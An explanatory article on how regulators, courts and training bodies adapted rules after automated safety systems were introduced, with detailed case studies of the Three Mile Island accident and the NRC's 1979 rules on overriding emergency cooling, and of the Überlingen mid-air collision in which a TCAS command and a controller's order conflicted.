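# How institutions adapt rules and oversight after introducing automated safety systems into human-operated domains

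## What changes when a machine takes over part of a safety job

An automated safety system is equipment that detects a hazard and then warns someone, gives an order or acts, without waiting for a person to ask. Nuclear reactors, airliners, trains, ships and cars use such equipment. In each of these domains, people did the work first, under rules about who gives instructions to whom, who needs which licence and whom a court may punish after an accident. Regulators, operating companies, courts and training bodies then have to rewrite these rules for the new equipment, often years after it enters service and sometimes only after people have died.

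How much institutions have to rewrite their rules depends largely on how much authority the equipment has. A smoke alarm only warns, and the people in the house decide whether to leave, look for the fire or open a window to clear the smoke from burnt toast. The red lights at an automatic level crossing require drivers to stop when a train approaches, whatever they think of the danger, but the drivers still do the braking. An automatic emergency brake in a car applies the brakes itself if its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver does nothing.

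A safety device can take over more of a job as engineers develop it. One example is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners, which the sociologist Johannes Weyer examines at length in *Creating Order in Hybrid Systems* (2005). The first generation of TCAS gave pilots information and left the decision to them, while the second gives a precise command to climb or descend. The pilot flies the plane in both cases, but the rule book has to change because a command requires a rule on whether to obey it. Madeleine Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), cites a finer scale with ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. For anyone writing rules, the step from warning to commanding matters most, because a person can disobey a command.

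### The person who judges the machine

Weyer uses the term hybrid system for an operation in which people and automated devices both make decisions that affect the outcome. He counts devices as decision makers because, in practice, someone who watches a car stop just short of a child cannot tell whether the driver or the brake assistant braked, and often both did. He borrows a scale of agency from two other sociologists, Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, which runs from causing a change (as a dishwasher does), through choosing between alternatives (as an autopilot does), to acting with an intention. They leave open whether a machine can have intentions, and prefer to study when people attribute intentions to machines. A safety system creates problems for existing rules as soon as it chooses between alternatives and a person has to live with the choice, whether or not the system has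 intentions.

These decisions also need coordinating, and Weyer distinguishes two ways to do it. Under central control, a body with a view of the whole system gives orders that everyone obeys, as in air traffic control and railways. Under decentralised self-organisation, participants adjust to one another using local information, and order results without anyone directing it. Its advocates argue that participants know things no central controller can know. Weyer worries that the result may suit only the participants. For example, a navigation system takes a driver round a traffic jam without checking whether the detour is sensible for traffic as a whole.

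TCAS introduced self-organisation into a domain that had been run by central control. The units on two converging aircraft exchange signals to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends, without involving the controller on the ground. Weyer argues from the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen that the two approaches are incompatible. Either the controller holds the responsibility or the system distributes it, and "you cannot do both at once". This seems too strong, because a priority rule, which states in writing which instruction prevails when two conflict, can let both operate if everyone has the same rule. Weyer also thinks a data link from TCAS to the controller would help, and his article *Modes of Governance of Hybrid Systems* describes aviation as a field that is trying out combinations of the two.

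An automated safety system changes the job of the person working with it. Before TCAS, a pilot on a collision course decided whether to climb or descend, which Weyer calls a first-order decision. With TCAS, the equipment makes that decision, and the pilot makes a harder, second-order one about whether the command is correct and whether to rely on it. In what Weyer calls the automation paradox, the designers exclude the human from the decision, but the human comes back in at the worst moment, with perhaps 40 seconds of flying time left and a very incomplete picture of the other aircraft.

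Responding to an emergency is also hard to practise. Safety equipment that works well prevents the situations operators would learn from, so they have little experience when an emergency happens. Old habits get in the way too. Weyer recalls that after changing cars he spent a couple of weeks tapping the spot on the steering wheel where the speed control button used to be. That does little harm in a car, but a pilot who has spent a career obeying ground controllers has the same kind of unlearning to do, and under stress people fall back on what they learned first.

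One response is to remove the second-order decision as well, by connecting the equipment directly to the controls. Weyer doubts that this removes the human, and thinks it only moves the border between human and machine. Someone still has to decide when the system should switch from routine to emergency mode. If the pilot does not do that in flight, a software engineer does it long beforehand, typically without any experience of flying. This argument is about where errors happen. Automatic execution might still lead to fewer accidents, and Weyer gives no figures either way.

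He ends with a "double trap". If a society relies on devices that coordinate among themselves, the system may get out of control, with irreversible consequences. If it builds a control structure to prevent this, the structure may become totalitarian and destroy people's ability to organise themselves and learn. For the second half of the trap, he draws on Gene Rochlin's book *Trapped in the Net* (1998), which used cases from offices, computer trading and the military. Rochlin argued that networks of supposedly independent units end up under tighter central control and lose "slack", the spare room people need to deal with the unexpected.

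The loss of slack is a concrete problem in safety work, even if "totalitarian" is a strong word for a cockpit procedure. A rule that the operator must always obey the machine fails when the machine is wrong, while a rule that permits an override (stopping the system, switching it off or going against it) fails when the operator is wrong. Weyer offers no solution. He lists four possible futures for air traffic, including leaving ground controllers in charge and flying every aircraft by remote control from a single centre. One of the four relies less on equipment and more on a safety culture shared by the organisations involved.

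### Fifteen years of learning in use

Weyer writes that a radically new technology will presumably need at least 15 years of learning in real use, with incidents and accidents along the way. He expects that new institutions will probably take longer, and by institutions he means trust between people and devices and new ways of controlling the devices.

The number has little support. Elsewhere in the same paper, Weyer writes that it mostly takes *about* 15 years, and the evidence he cites is his own earlier case studies in aviation, road traffic and military technology. One of these, *Society as a laboratory* (Krohn and Weyer, 1994), does not derive the figure, but its cases do support the underlying claim that some faults show up only once a technology is in use.

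In 1975, someone at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for leaks and started a serious fire. The main American study of reactor safety, published the year before, had not considered burning cable insulation as a possible cause of a major accident. When engineers later ran simulations that included a candle, they found deficiencies in the electrical safety systems of almost all American reactors. Aegis, an automated air-defence system on US Navy ships, missed 6 of 16 targets in its first demonstration. Its designers had prepared it to face Soviet weapons, and when the navy first used it in combat, against Libya in 1986, its software could not identify Libya's Western-made missiles.

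Krohn and Weyer conclude from such cases that a theory about preventing accidents can be fully tested only by the accidents it is meant to prevent. Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, objected that an experiment needs a hypothesis, and that the assumptions that fail in an accident are usually ones nobody had stated or even noticed, so there is no hypothesis for the failure to correct. Krohn and Weyer answer that experts often do know the assumptions and only the public does not. That may be true of reactor physics, but it is less obviously true of assumptions about people, such as how fast a pilot will react to an alarm. Wynne's objection matters in practice for these assumptions, because a regulator can learn that one was false only if somebody wrote it down beforehand.

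The estimate also doesn't define when the period starts or ends. It could start at the first test, at the first use in service, or on the day the law makes the equipment compulsory. It could end when accidents become rare, or when someone has shown that people follow the new rule. These points may be many years apart. Testing the estimate on a real technology requires at least five dates: first use, compulsory use, the accident that forced a change, the change in the rules, and the first measurement of whether people comply.

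The last of these also matters because new safety equipment can change how hard people push a system. Weyer cites Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, as observing that operators tend to use up part of the safety gain by increasing the load. Weyer also cites Stephan Cramer for a case from nineteenth-century shipping, where new safety devices led ships to go faster and so created new risks. Counting how many aircraft or ships carry the equipment would not show this change.

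### Control, blame and liability

Accidents happen while the learning goes on, and somebody has to answer for them. In 2011 Weyer and Gudela Grote of ETH Zürich organised a workshop on this problem in the NeTWork series, for academics and practitioners from several fields. *Control and accountability in highly-automated systems* (Marsden, 2011) summarises the discussion for decision-makers.

Control and accountability used to go together. Operators have control to the extent that they can understand what the system is doing and change it, and they are accountable if others can demand an explanation and impose consequences. Automation takes away some of their control but tends to leave them just as accountable. *Liability and automation* (2011), a European conference paper, describes this gap in air traffic. Liability depended almost exclusively on what pilots and controllers did or failed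 to do, although automation had removed some of their tasks and left them supervising others they used to perform. The paper proposes that responsibilities and liabilities be reallocated to match the change in the work.

Elish called the result of this mismatch a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system. This can happen by accident or by intention. Her two main cases are the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, which killed 228 people. The Air France pilots flew an Airbus in which a computer relays the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew immediately had to switch from supervising to flying by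 hand. Much of the later commentary focused on how easily the pilots could have corrected the fatal error.

Krohn and Weyer described the same pattern 25 years earlier. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a warship equipped with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators concluded that Aegis had worked properly and blamed human error. Krohn and Weyer argue that a badly built interface between crew and machine is also a human error, made by its designers.

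Elish grants that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island led to the accident and made it worse. But she objects that attention to those actions hides the people who designed the control room, managed the plant and regulated the industry. She relies heavily on press coverage and popular accounts of a few famous accidents, so her evidence establishes that the pattern exists, but not how common it is or whether courts and regulators agree with the newspapers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026; AUC is a score for a model's performance) makes a similar complaint, arguing that many current approaches to AI safety push responsibility onto front-line developers or the people who use the product.

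An operator's responsibility is the duty to perform a task, while liability is legal exposure to punishment or damages after harm. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), a study of safety-critical systems that contain AI, makes finer distinctions. Role responsibility is the set of duties that comes with a job, and is what "responsibility" means here. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, and moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame for it. Legal liability means having to pay compensation, submit to a court order or face punishment.

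Duty and liability do not always go together, even in ordinary situations. An employer may have to pay for damage that an employee caused, although the employer did nothing wrong. A train driver may fail in the duty to watch for a signal, but if an automatic brake stops the train in time, no one is liable because there is no harm. A legislature can therefore change one without changing the other. It could release a driver from the duty to watch the road while the car drives itself, and still require that driver, or the driver's insurer, to pay for a crash.

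Ryan and colleagues argue that gaps in responsibility should be closed, more for safety than for punishment, because an organisation that does not know who was supposed to do what cannot learn from a failure. They reject a view they attribute to Munch, that such a gap can be good because it spares individuals unfair blame and the burden of deciding. They propose writing down the tasks of everyone involved, including engineers and suppliers, before the system enters service. They also hold that good safety practice depends on staff reporting incidents without fear of blame. If they are right, the moral crumple zone is unfair to the operator and also makes it harder to learn from incidents. An operator who expects to be blamed has a reason not to report them, and the long period of learning that Weyer describes depends on those reports.

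### Four questions for every case

Any institution that brings an automated safety system into work that people run has to settle four matters.

- Which instruction prevails? People and equipment will sometimes disagree, and so will two pieces of equipment. The priority rule has to cover both situations and make clear when, if ever, an operator may override the system.
- Who answers for the result? This includes the duty to perform each task and the liability if harm follows, which may fall on different people or companies.
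- Who is trained for what? Operators need to know what the equipment does, but they also need practice in the second-order decision, and they may have to unlearn a habit that earlier training gave them.
- Who checks? Oversight means checking, by a regulator, an investigator or the operating company, that the system and the people using it perform as the rules assume. Testing the equipment is only part of it. As Kroll and colleagues point out, accidents can happen when every component works to its specification, so someone also has to find out what people actually do when the alarm sounds.

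## Three Mile Island: when reactor operators may stop an automatic safety system

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open on the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. Pumps started automatically to replace it. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they shut down one pump and throttled the other. This cut the flow to less than a tenth of its original rate, and much of the core melted.

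Federal design criteria had required emergency cooling at American power reactors since 1971, and at Three Mile Island it started as designed. But the operators had no sound instruction on when they could turn it off. Eight days after the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began issuing one. It set a priority rule with an exception, and specified temperatures and times that operators could check.

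### How the operators came to turn off the pumps

In this type of reactor, pumps push water through the core at about 2,150 pounds per square inch (psi), a pressure that keeps the water liquid at around 600°F (315°C). The hot water passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank connected to the reactor circuit, called the pressurizer, holds water with a cushion of steam above it, which absorbs changes in the water's volume. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself, so they inferred it from the level in the pressurizer.

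Just after 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The reactor water heated up and expanded, and at 2,255 psi a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to lower the pressure. Seconds later the reactor shut itself down, although radioactive decay kept producing about 6 percent of the earlier heat. The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, when the pressure was back to 2,205 psi, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A control panel light showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut.

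After two minutes the pressure had dropped to about 1,600 psi. This triggered high-pressure injection, in which two large pumps began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, a control room operator, shut one pump down and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute. He had seen the pressurizer level rising fast and expected the system to go "solid", meaning completely full of water, with no steam cushion. Pressure in a solid system is hard to control and can damage equipment, and the operators had been trained to avoid going solid. They then drained water from the reactor circuit.

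The operators had other signs of a leak. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe usually ran hot, and the shift supervisor attributed the reading to residual heat. More than 100 alarms had gone off within minutes, and Craig Faust, the other control room operator, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

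The system lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity, in the first 100 minutes. Someone closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., but the operators did not turn full injection back on until about 7:20, and then kept it on for only 18 minutes.

### Why the level rose while water was being lost

Water boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure. Water is saturated when it is at the boiling point for its pressure, so any further drop in pressure turns some of it to steam. Water below that point is subcooled, and the number of degrees below it is the safety margin. The chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) contains enough readings to follow this margin through the accident. The boiling points here come from standard steam tables.

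| Time into the accident | Pressure (psi) | Water leaving the core | Boiling point at that pressure | Subcooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 2,147 | 611°F | about 646°F | about 35°F |
| 6 minutes | 1,350 | 584°F | about 584°F | none |
| 20 to 60 minutes | about 1,015 | about 550°F | about 548°F | none |

At six minutes the water was cooler than at the start, but it boiled because the pressure had fallen so far. Steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water up into the pressurizer, toward the open valve at the top. The level in the pressurizer rose while the system was losing water, much as lemonade rises up the neck of a shaken bottle when it is opened. The operators had trained for leaks in the water pipes, which would have made level and pressure fall together.

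### The same mistake, eighteen months earlier

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactors both there and at Three Mile Island. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* how his crew, like the one at Three Mile Island, saw the pressurizer level rise and turned off the injection. Five licensed operators took part in the decision or went along with it. After about 20 minutes Derivan realised what was happening, and the crew recovered the plant.

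Bert Dunn managed the analysis of emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox. In a memo of February 1978, Dunn (1978), in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, pointed out that Davis-Besse had kept losing water for 20 to 30 minutes while the level looked high. He thought the plant had been lucky, because it was running at very low power with almost fresh fuel. At full power and with used fuel, he wrote, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He proposed that operators should be allowed to stop high-pressure injection under two conditions only:

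- The low-pressure injection pumps were delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps could, and had done so steadily for about 10 minutes.
- The pressure was back to its normal 2,200 or 2,250 psi, and the water leaving the core was no hotter than in normal operation (605 or 630°F, depending on the plant).

The warning came 13 months before the accident. The President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the warning "fell between the cracks" and could have prevented the accident if the company had acted on it.

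Some of the company's staff objected. Another engineer there, Kelly, had raised the matter in November 1977, and Derivan reproduces the reply from a colleague, Walters. Walters thought the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly, given their training. He also stated the assumption behind that training, that pressure and pressurizer level move in the same direction during a leak. The Davis-Besse event had already shown this to be false. Walters was more worried about the danger of leaving the pumps on, and remarked sarcastically that doing so would pressure-test the whole system every time they started.

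The department that dealt with customers shared this worry. In August 1978 its manager, Donald Hallman, wrote that his department had not passed Dunn's advice to the plants because running the pumps for longer might fill the system completely with water. He asked another department to settle the question. The plants had still received no new instruction when the accident happened, partly because nobody had resolved this reasonable technical disagreement.

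Other warnings stalled too. According to the President's Commission, an NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this error, but the NRC did not tell the utilities. In April 1978, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox an analysis of rising level combined with falling pressure. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer and did not alert its customers. It also had not told them that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants before the accident.

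Derivan objects to the verdict of operator error for this reason. He says that candidates failed the company's certification exam if they let injection fill the system, and that operators learned the wrong response to a leak at the top of the pressurizer on its simulator. He has an obvious interest because he made the same decision himself, but the Walters memo supports his account of the training. He also believes, based only on inference, that the investigators understood all this and deliberately left it out, partly because the plant's owner was about to sue the manufacturer. Even without that claim, the case fits what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

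### The rule of April 1979

The NRC sent the first version of its instructions to Babcock & Wilcox plants on 5 April 1979. On 14 April it sent *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) to plants with Westinghouse reactors, telling them to instruct their operators not to override automatic safety equipment "unless continued operation of engineered safety features will result in unsafe plant conditions". It gave the example of a threat to the reactor vessel, the thick steel container around the core. Cold water under high pressure can crack the vessel.

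For high-pressure injection the NRC was more specific. Once low pressure had started the pumps, operators had to leave them on until one of two conditions held:

- Both low-pressure injection pumps had been running and delivering water for at least 20 minutes, at a rate that would keep the plant stable.
- High-pressure injection had run for 20 minutes, and the water in all the pipes entering and leaving the reactor was at least 50°F below its boiling point.

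If the margin fell below 50°F after the pumps stopped, the operators had to restart them. They were also not allowed to rely on the pressurizer level alone, or to base a decision on any single reading when they had others to check it against.

The third row of the table shows how this would have worked at Three Mile Island. Suppose the operators had left the pumps on and, 25 minutes into the accident, read 1,015 psi and 550°F. The exception for unsafe conditions would not apply, because the pressure was less than half its normal value and did not threaten the vessel. The first condition would not be met, because low-pressure pumps cannot push water into a system at 1,015 psi. The second requires the pumps to have run long enough, which they would have after 23 minutes, but it also requires the water to be at least 50 degrees below boiling. Water at that pressure boils at about 548°F, so it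 would have to be at 498°F or below, about 50 degrees cooler than it was. The operators would have to keep the pumps on and, if the temperature did not change, could stop them only after the pressure had climbed to about 1,530 psi. The calculation does not use the pressurizer level, which had persuaded Frederick to act.

Dunn's version leads to the same decision for these readings but is stricter in other situations. At 1,600 psi and 500°F, for example, the water is more than 100 degrees below boiling, so an operator could stop the pumps after 20 minutes under the NRC's rule, whereas Dunn wanted the pressure back to normal first.

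The rule let operators override the automatic system only when particular instruments supported doing so. It also changed what they learned about overfilling. For a small leak where operators had started injection themselves, a May 1978 procedure had told them to bypass the safety signal and throttle the flow to hold the pressurizer at 220 inches. *Criteria for Securing High Pressure Injection Flow Following Automatic Actuation of ESAS*, a training sheet written after the accident, taught them that filling the pressurizer is a serious problem only when the water is subcooled. The earlier concern about overfilling had not included that condition.

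The NRC also sought changes to the equipment. At some Westinghouse plants, injection started automatically only if pressure and pressurizer level were both low. In a leak like the one at Three Mile Island, the level rises, so the pumps might not have started. The NRC told these plants to set the controls so that low pressure alone would start injection. In *IE Bulletin 79-05B*, it asked Babcock & Wilcox plants for new settings that would shut the reactor down before the relief valve opened.

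### Corrections to the rule

The NRC issued its first correction four days later, in *Bulletin 79-06A (Revision No. 1)* (1979). With the new Westinghouse settings, testing the pressure sensors would set off an injection, so the revision let plants restore the old settings during tests.

A larger change concerned the coolant pumps, which circulate water through the core and are separate from the injection pumps. At Three Mile Island, the operators switched them off when they began to shake, and the core was later damaged. In April the NRC therefore told plants to keep some of them running. Reactor manufacturers then calculated that with certain small leaks, running the pumps would push out more water and could leave the core uncovered for longer. In July the NRC reversed its instruction. Its *Bulletins 79-05C & 79-06C* (1979) required operators to switch off all the coolant pumps immediately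 if the reactor shut down and low pressure started injection. Plants also had to keep two licensed operators in the control room at all times, so that someone was free to switch off the pumps.

By October the NRC was asking whether "immediately" was too strict. The NRC's *Summary of Meeting Held on October 12, 1979* (1979) describes a discussion in which the three manufacturers and the plant owners agreed that operators needed time to work out whether they had a leak. NRC staff stressed that operators had to understand that the instruction was not an arbitrary NRC decision. Babcock & Wilcox had already finished training its customers' operators and did not want to confuse them with another interim rule.

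The same meeting dealt with the conditions for stopping injection. Each manufacturer had written its own since April, and everyone agreed that there should be one simple set for all plants and that it did not need an arbitrary minimum time such as 20 minutes. Dunn had similarly argued in his memo that the time at which injection catches up with the reactor's heat varies and "cannot be specified as a fixed number".

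The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of independent experts that advises the NRC, made a more basic criticism. In *Additional ACRS Comments on the RCP Trip and HPI Termination Criteria* (July 1980), it warned that the rule prevented operators from stopping injection too early, but did not cover when they should stop it if the plant had never needed it. Fairly ordinary disturbances can start the pumps. If the pumps then fill the system, water comes out through relief valves, and a valve may stick open and cause the kind of leak the rule was meant to deal with. At some Westinghouse plants, the injection pumps could also fail if operators did not stop them promptly at high pressure. The committee listed events at three plants between September 1979 and January 1980 that the new criteria had affected, and noted that some criteria had changed as a result.

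The committee's letter also contains limited early evidence on whether operators complied. Since the rule came in, operators had switched off the coolant pumps as instructed in four events, none of which turned out to involve a leak in the reactor circuit. Nobody was hurt and no plant suffered significant damage, but there were complaints that operators lost a means of controlling pressure when the pumps stopped. These events suggest that operators followed the instruction, and that they mostly had to follow it when it wasn't needed. However, four events are very few, and they concern the coolant pumps rather than the injection rule. By 1985, owners of Westinghouse plants had developed three alternatives to low pressure as the signal for switching off the pumps, and the NRC reviewed them.

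In the first months, the NRC did its checking largely by letter. Plants had ten days to answer most of the April bulletin, and NRC staff evaluated the answers. Schwencer, an NRC branch chief, sent one evaluation to the owner of the North Anna plant in Virginia, which was also one of the three plants on the committee's list, with a warning that more corrective action might follow. A written reply can show that a plant has changed a procedure, but not how the new procedure will work in a real event.

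### New procedures, new training and INPO

Before the accident, emergency procedures were organised by event. Operators had to diagnose what had gone wrong and then follow the instructions for that event. This fails if the diagnosis is wrong, and the crew at Three Mile Island did not realise for more than two hours that they had a leak. After the accident, the NRC required procedures based on symptoms. Operators now check whether the core is covered and cooled and whether heat has somewhere to go, and they respond to whatever is failing, even if they don't know the cause. The 50°F condition works this way, because it applies whether or not there is a leak. The dispute over the coolant pumps is also an argument for this approach, because the advisory committee thought it "quite optimistic" to hope that operators could clearly tell a small leak from a disturbance elsewhere in the plant.

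Control rooms also got a meter that displays the subcooling margin, so operators no longer had to calculate it from two readings and a steam table. The NRC required a shift technical advisor, someone with engineering training who could stand back from the controls and assess the whole plant. Procedures for small leaks, and training in them, were due by the end of 1979. In July 1983 the NRC set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift, according to its *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*.

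A 1987 rule made simulators a regular part of operator licensing. Simulator practice is only as good as the physics programmed into it, and if Derivan is right, the simulator he trained on made operators more confident in the wrong response. Practice in the plant itself got less attention, and as of the end of 1984 the NRC listed plant drills as a low-priority action item from the accident.

In December 1979 the industry set up its own oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO accredits training programmes and sends teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, to visit and grade plants. Utilities had a strong motive to watch one another, because another accident anywhere could close all their plants. They also had reason to think that some utilities were weak. Bruce Babbitt, a member of the President's Commission, wrote of "many indications" that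 the company running Three Mile Island was not an aberration.

Critics object that the utilities pay for INPO and that it keeps its plant assessments confidential. INPO replies that people speak more freely in private. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO's criticism helped to force out senior executives only after that. This suggests that INPO can find problems but depends on a public regulator with the power to close a plant.

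American reactors had far fewer unplanned automatic shutdowns by the end of the 1980s, as one would expect if operation and maintenance had improved. But procedures, training, equipment and inspection all changed in the same decade, so it is hard to say how much any one of these reforms achieved. The number of shutdowns also doesn't measure whether a crew would leave the injection pumps on when it should.

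### Reactors designed to need no operator action

Some newer reactor designs are meant to stay safe after an accident even if nobody acts. The NRC has written rules for operators at such plants in Part 53 of its regulations. It finalised Part 53 in March 2026, more than a year before the legal deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Companies can still apply under the older rules instead.

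To qualify as a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", a plant must meet five criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026). Three require the company to show, through its safety case, its risk assessment and its analysis of who does what, that the plant meets the safety limits without human action. Another requires that no important human action is needed even as a backup layer of protection. The remaining criterion, which is the most relevant to Three Mile Island, is that no credible human error, whether an action or an omission, may disable the safety features. A plant where an operator can turn off the emergency cooling by mistake would not qualify. Every other plant under Part 53 is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", and its operators need individual licences.

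Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operators* (2026), the NRC issues a general licence to anyone whose job at a self-reliant plant may involve handling the controls. The licence is valid only at the plants where that person works, and the operator must follow the plant's procedures. The NRC can suspend an individual's licence, for example for a wilful violation or conduct that endangers the plant.

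The employer takes over much of the checking. It trains and examines the operators and sends the NRC their names once a year. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* (2026), it must also ensure that they can evaluate emergency conditions and start a reactor shutdown. The operators therefore keep some responsibility in an emergency, although the safety analysis may not rely on them. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires that the shift be able to call on someone with engineering expertise "during all plant conditions", in case it meets a situation that neither procedures nor training cover. This arrangement can replace the dedicated shift technical advisor.

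Part 53 largely removes the question of when an operator may override an automatic safety system by requiring a design in which a mistaken override does no harm. This shifts the judgment from operators to the designers and the NRC staff who decide whether a design meets the five criteria, and they have to anticipate every credible error. Before 1979, the engineers who trained reactor operators had not correctly worked out what a leak at the top of the pressurizer would do. Designers and NRC staff could make a similar mistake with a new design, and the rules are too recent for operating experience to have tested them.

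Outside review of such judgements is also changing. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the advisory committee on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, to help meet faster licensing deadlines (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The first self-reliant designs should still get a full review, since first-of-a-kind designs remain within the committee's scope, but later plants that repeat an approved design may get less. In September the NRC also proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules that would apply to existing plants too (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

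## The Überlingen collision: whom a pilot obeys when machine and controller disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. An air traffic controller in Zurich ordered the Russian crew to descend. Just as the controller finished speaking, the jet's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, signaled the crew to climb, while the cargo jet's TCAS signaled its crew to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard the two jets.

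American airlines began flying with TCAS around 1990, and it became compulsory in the United States at the end of 1993 for airliners with more than 30 seats. Europe followed in 2000, with a transition period that ran into 2001. But in 2002 the documents that pilots worked from were still inconsistent about whether an RA took priority over a controller's instruction. The NRC's 1979 rule had let reactor operators resolve a conflict with their equipment by checking temperatures and waiting 20 minutes. A pilot has about half a minute, and the result also depends on what the other aircraft's crew does.

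### How TCAS works

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the devices that report an aircraft's height to radar. It works out the distance from how long the reply takes, and the closing speed from successive replies. The computer scientist Ladkin (2004), in *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*, gives the basic formula for the time left before two aircraft meet:

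τ = R / (−dR/dt)

R is the distance between the aircraft, and dR/dt is the rate at which it changes. When the distance is shrinking, dR/dt is negative, so the minus sign makes the time positive. Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 1,000 knots would meet in 10/1,000 of an hour, or 36 seconds. At 500 knots, they would take 72 seconds to cover the same distance, which is why TCAS uses time rather than distance as its trigger.

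Above 20,000 feet, the crew gets a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before the aircraft are predicted to meet. This is only a warning, and pilots are not supposed to manoeuvre because of it. If the two aircraft are still too close in height at about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA). Newer versions use a more complicated formula, but dividing distance by closing speed gives nearly the right answer for Überlingen. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air accident investigation bureau, the two aircraft were flying at right angles to each other at 506 and 489 knots, so they were closing at about 704 knots. They were 9.94 nautical miles apart at the traffic advisory, or 51 seconds from meeting, and 7.11 nautical miles apart at the RA, or 36 seconds from meeting.

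A resolution advisory (RA) covers only vertical manoeuvres, not turns. The crew has five seconds to start the manoeuvre and should then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. If that isn't enough, TCAS can raise the required rate to 2,500 feet a minute or, under certain conditions, reverse the direction.

The units on two aircraft coordinate which one climbs so that, where possible, the flight paths don't cross. The cargo jet at Überlingen was about 50 feet lower than the Russian aircraft, so its crew got the order to descend.

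### When only one crew obeys

Suppose aircraft A and B are flying level at the same height. TCAS orders A to climb and B to descend, but a controller has just told A's crew to descend. An aircraft that climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute moves 750 feet in half a minute. Ignoring the time the crews need to react, there are four possible results:

| Aircraft A | Aircraft B | Height difference after 30 seconds |
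|---|---|---|
| Climbs (obeys TCAS) | Descends (obeys TCAS) | 1,500 feet |
| Climbs (obeys TCAS) | Stays level | 750 feet |
| Descends (obeys the controller) | Stays level | 750 feet |
| Descends (obeys the controller) | Descends (obeys TCAS) | None |

In the last row, only one crew obeys TCAS and the aircraft are still at the same height. If neither crew had obeyed it, as in the third row, the aircraft would have passed 750 feet apart. The aircraft would miss each other if both crews followed TCAS, or if both followed a good instruction from the controller, but they could collide if one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

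The *ACAS Bulletin* (2002) from EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, was nearly finished when the Überlingen collision happened. It describes an earlier incident in which a Boeing 737 and a smaller ATR 72 were flying towards each other at 7,000 feet. The 737 pilot obeyed the controller and descended, despite a resolution advisory (RA) to climb from the aircraft's collision avoidance system. The ATR pilot followed an RA to descend, then a second RA to descend faster, and went so low that the ATR came into conflict with a third aircraft at 5,000 feet. EUROCONTROL calculated that if both pilots had followed their RAs, each would have had to move only 300 feet.

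Two other cases in the bulletin show that doing nothing is much safer than doing the opposite of what an RA instructs. In both, a 737 at its maximum altitude got an RA to climb. One pilot managed only about 100 feet, which still helped because the other aircraft was descending. The other pilot decided the aircraft couldn't climb but wanted to do something, and descended towards an aircraft that was also descending. EUROCONTROL advises pilots to stay level if climbing is impossible.

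### A near-collision over Japan

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 carrying 677 people in total, were converging over Japan. A trainee controller, working under a supervisor, meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's call sign. The 747's captain began to descend. TCAS then ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

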